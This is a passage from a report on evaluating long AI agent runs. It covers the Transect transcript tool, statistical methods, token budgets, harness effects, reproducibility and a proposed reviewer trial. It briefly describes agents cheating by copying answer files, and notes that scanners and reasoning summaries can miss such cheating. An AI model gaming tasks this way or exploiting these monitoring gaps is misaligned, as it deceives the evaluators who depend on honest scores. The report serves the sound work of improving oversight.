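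The five runs also share a task, and something about the payroll software may encourage testing. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) found that models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt on most tasks in GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants. If this were true of every task, five attempts at each of four tasks would be no better evidence about a new task than one attempt at each. With money for 20 runs, an evaluator would learn more about a model's general ability from 20 different tasks, but would still need some repeats to find out whether the agent is consistent.

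### Making expensive runs go further

HiBayES is AISI's software for fitting hierarchical models, which account for how evaluation attempts are grouped into tasks, and tasks into subject areas. These models estimate all the levels together, so results on one task can inform the estimate for another.

Suppose an agent passes one of its two attempts at the payroll task and 80% of its attempts at similar tasks. The two payroll attempts alone give an estimated pass rate of 50%. A hierarchical model would give an estimate between 50% and 80%, closer to 80% if pass rates vary little from task to task. This approach, called partial pooling, makes estimates steadier when each task has only a few attempts, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

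Ignoring the groups can also create false findings. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a follow-up that uses the same software, compared four statistical methods and found that those that ignored the groups gave biased estimates, which could make two models look different without good reason. NIST has found that a statistical model of this general type can measure uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods, although it relies on more assumptions.

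An evaluator could apply these methods to figures from Transect, such as the share of Testing turns in each run. But with only one run per model, the data don't show how much runs of the same model vary. The software can still produce an interval, but its width will depend on what the evaluator assumed about that variation.

Stopping rules also save money, by ending repeats that no longer add much. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes AISI's optstop package, which recalculates the likely range for the score as results come in and stops once that range is narrower than a width the evaluator has chosen. Pilditch tried it on nine evaluations, each with about 200 questions or writing tasks and ten attempts at each. It would have cut between 57% and 97% of the attempts and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

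Savings on long agent runs would probably be much smaller. Pilditch warns that smaller designs leave less to cut, and after four attempts at one task the range is usually far too wide to stop. A model that succeeds 1% of the time also has about a 60% chance of failing its first 50 attempts, so it could look incapable. optstop therefore delays stopping when the estimated success rate is below 1%, by treating the range as five times wider than it is. Evaluators with a mixture of tasks may get the most from optstop by stopping the short, predictable ones early and using the savings for more long runs.

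### Which attempt the report shows

If the evaluator doesn't choose an attempt, Transect analyses the earliest one recorded as a success, or the earliest of all if none succeeded. An agent that passes a task 20% of the time has about a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, and the report would then show a success. Someone who took this for a typical run would overestimate how often the agent succeeds.

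The default can also spoil a comparison. If model A passes nine attempts out of ten and model B passes one, the evaluator would be comparing an ordinary run by A with B's only success, and the two models might look equally competent. A recorded success may also be the result of cheating. If the payroll agent fails three times without cheating and then passes by copying the answers, Transect will pick the fourth attempt. That attempt would be useful to an evaluator looking for cheating, but a poor guide to how the agent normally works.

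Pilditch and colleagues advise evaluators who need every attempt or a planned sample to select the attempts themselves. Analysing every attempt avoids the problem. If that costs too much, the evaluator can pick attempts at random before looking at the scores, and report how many of all the attempts passed.

### The token budget

Even a fair choice of attempts shows only how the model behaved in one setup, and the token budget alone can make a large difference. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that about 8% of the tasks in a set of cyber tests were solved only when models could use at least 10 million tokens. AISI also estimated the longest cyber tasks that models could complete 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person would need. For the strongest models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

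The gain from a larger token budget depends on the starting budget. On two sets of software tasks, AISI found an improvement of about 25% when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The technical paper on this work, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), reports gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 percentage points on the same two sets, measured from the largest budgets that published evaluations typically use, about 7 million and 16 million tokens. So most of the benefit seems to come at smaller budgets. On a set of 12 hard maths problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points, though the gain varied widely.

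If the payroll agent hits its token limit halfway through a repair, the evaluator can't tell from that run whether it would have finished. Comparing two agents' timelines is also unfair if one had a higher token limit, because the extra tokens may have let it do the testing that the other agent seems to have neglected.

### The harness

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites gaps of up to nearly 48 percentage points between scores for the same model in different harnesses. But most such comparisons use a single run of each combination of model and harness, so part of the gap may be due to luck.

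In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in three harnesses, mainly on software bugs. They also reran models with nothing changed to measure how much results vary by chance. Switching harness typically changed the result on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. No harness was best for every model.

Some combinations of model and harness did show a real effect. With Qwen3.8-27B, a harness called OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two on a larger set of tasks. Many of the model's responses hit the length limit, and OpenCode didn't prompt it to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of the other harnesses, but this was on the 45 hard tasks, where chance has more influence. An evaluator therefore can't measure a harness's effect on one model and assume it will have the same effect on another.

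Testing models on more tasks does not replace testing them in more harnesses. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) rated how dependable rankings are on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of model-harness combinations scored at least 0.94, but rankings of the models themselves scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Even unlimited similar tasks would raise the dependability of model rankings by no more than about 0.10. Runs from a single harness therefore support conclusions about the model in that harness much better than conclusions about the model in general.

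### A comparison that could test a cause

Pilditch and colleagues suggest changing the permissions an agent starts with, then comparing how it uses its time and tokens. To test whether early access leaves more room for research, an evaluator could settle the following before the first run:

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Setup A | The agent asks for permissions as it needs them |
| Setup B | The agent has all the permissions from the start |
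| Kept the same | Model and harness versions, prompt, tools, token budget, rules for the operator |
| Runs | Six research tasks, each with three runs in each setup, in random order |
| Main measure | New-work tokens used on research |
| Other measures | Grades from experts who don't know the setup; number of operator messages |
| Labels | One Spec and one set of judge settings for all the runs |

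The random order protects against changes over time, such as a model update during the experiment. The repeats show how much the results vary when the setup stays the same.

For each run, the evaluator uses Transect's tables to add up `new_work` for the research activities. (In a run with many sub-agents, they would need a custom scanner to label the delegated work.) They then average the totals from the three runs of each task in each setup and subtract setup A's average from setup B's, which gives one difference per task.

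Suppose the six differences are 80,000, 30,000, −20,000, 110,000, 50,000 and 50,000 tokens. The average is 50,000, with a 95% interval from about 4,000 to 96,000. Although the 36 runs might contain 20,000 turns, the interval only just excludes zero. This would be reasonable evidence that early permissions lead this agent to do more research on tasks like these.

The evaluator should avoid using research's share of the tokens as the main measure, because that share can rise without the agent doing any more research. If an agent uses 10 million tokens, including 2 million on permissions and 1 million on research, research makes up 10% of the total. Removing the work on permissions would raise this to 12.5%. The grades are included because an agent can do more research without doing it better.

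Each CRUX agent could spend up to $3,000 on model calls, so 36 runs with that budget could cost up to $108,000, not counting the judges or the experts. Trying the design on shorter tasks first would make sense.

### What a transcript may leave out

A harness records only what its developers built it to record. If a tool fails and the harness doesn't log the failure, a reviewer may see the agent abandon a good method for no apparent reason and blame the agent's judgement.

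Transcripts can also omit the contents of files. A transcript may show that a sub-agent opened a draft at turn 200 but not the text it saw. If another agent rewrote the draft at turn 250, a reviewer who opens the final version could wrongly conclude that the sub-agent ignored an obvious mistake. Pilditch and colleagues recommend that harnesses record file versions, the results of file reads, and what sub-agents send back to the orchestrator.

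Some logs contain only a summary of the model's reasoning, and others contain no readable reasoning at all. Transect shows a summary if there is one, but the summary may leave out, for example, the sentence where the agent decided to copy the answers.

These gaps make it hard to prove that something didn't happen. Suppose a scanner finds no payroll run in which the agent opened the answer file. The agent might have printed every file in the folder with one command, while the scanner searched only for commands that named the file. To check, the evaluator could open the file in several ways in a test run and see which ones the scanner catches. A missing label also doesn't prove that something didn't happen. In both cases, until the evaluator has ruled out other explanations, they can accurately say only that they found no cases.

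*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's report of 2 December (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that help people catch agents misbehaving are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Reproducing an analysis

Someone who doubts a finding may want to repeat the analysis. To make that possible, Pilditch and colleagues recommend keeping:

- the original transcripts and a note of which sample and attempts the evaluator selected
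- the Spec, the judge settings and the reasons for choosing them
- the code for any custom scanners and report layers
- the exact directory that holds the scan results
- the versions of Transect, the judge models and other relevant software, with any local changes.

Transect can't rebuild its results from exported tables, so they aren't a substitute for the scan directory. The tables' version number refers to their format, not to the version of the package.

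There are three ways to repeat an analysis, and they test different things:

| Method | New answers from the judges? | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Reload the saved scan with `load()` | No | Whether the tables and report match the saved results |
| Run `transect()` again with the old response cache | Only where the cache has no matching answer | Whether the software gives the same results from the same answers |
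| Run `transect()` again with an empty response cache | Yes | How much the judges' answers vary |

Reloading is the quickest, but if the evaluator gives `load()` a folder containing several scans, it picks the most recently modified one, which may not be the right one. The evaluator also has to supply any custom layers again.

Matching labels don't count as a replication if the repeat still uses the old cache, even though Transect creates a new scan directory. To get fresh answers, the evaluator has to set `INSPECT_CACHE_DIR` to a new, empty directory before each repeat. The labels may also differ if the provider has since changed the judge model.

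These methods can confirm what an analysis found in an old run, but none of them runs the agent again, so they can't show whether it would behave the same way next time.

### Does Transect help reviewers?

Nobody has measured whether Transect helps reviewers work faster, miss fewer problems or make better decisions. The case study also cannot separate the benefit of the judges' labels from that of making a long transcript easier to navigate.

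A trial could test the timeline and excerpts separately from the judges by comparing three groups of reviews. Reviewers would use an ordinary transcript viewer with a search function in the first group, a Transect report with the recorded events and excerpts but no judges in the second, and the full report, with labels and summaries, in the third. Comparing the first two groups would show the value of the timeline and excerpts, and comparing the last two would show what the judges add.

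Suppose 24 reviewers each examine six different transcripts from a set of 12 long ones, using each type of tool on two of them, for a total of 144 reviews. The organisers would rotate the tools so that each transcript gets four reviews with each, and vary the order in case reviewers improve with practice. Ideally, an independent team would run the trial, since AISI and Meridian Labs built Transect.

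Experts would first have to read the 12 transcripts closely and agree on what a good reviewer should find. Some transcripts would contain cheating or a faulty setup, and others would have no serious problem, to reveal any false alarms. A few should contain a misleading label, like the Repairing label that the judges gave to copied answers, to test whether reviewers check the source or just trust the timeline.

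For each transcript, the reviewer would list the problems, point to the evidence and decide whether the score was fit to use. Graders who didn't know which tool the reviewer had used would compare the answers with the experts' list. The organisers would record the time each review took and add the time and money spent writing the Spec and running the judges, because otherwise Transect could seem to save time when it had only moved the work to someone else.

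The 144 reviews wouldn't be independent, because some reviewers are more skilled and some transcripts are harder. A hierarchical model could account for both. Even then, 12 transcripts would be a small sample, and a result from software repair might not apply to cyber tests or scientific research.

The organisers should look at speed and accuracy together. If reviewers with the full report finished in half the time but missed more of the cheating, the report would be a poor replacement for careful reading, though it might still help them decide which runs to read first. If reviewers with the full report did no better than those who had it without labels, evaluators could leave out the judges and save the cost of running them.
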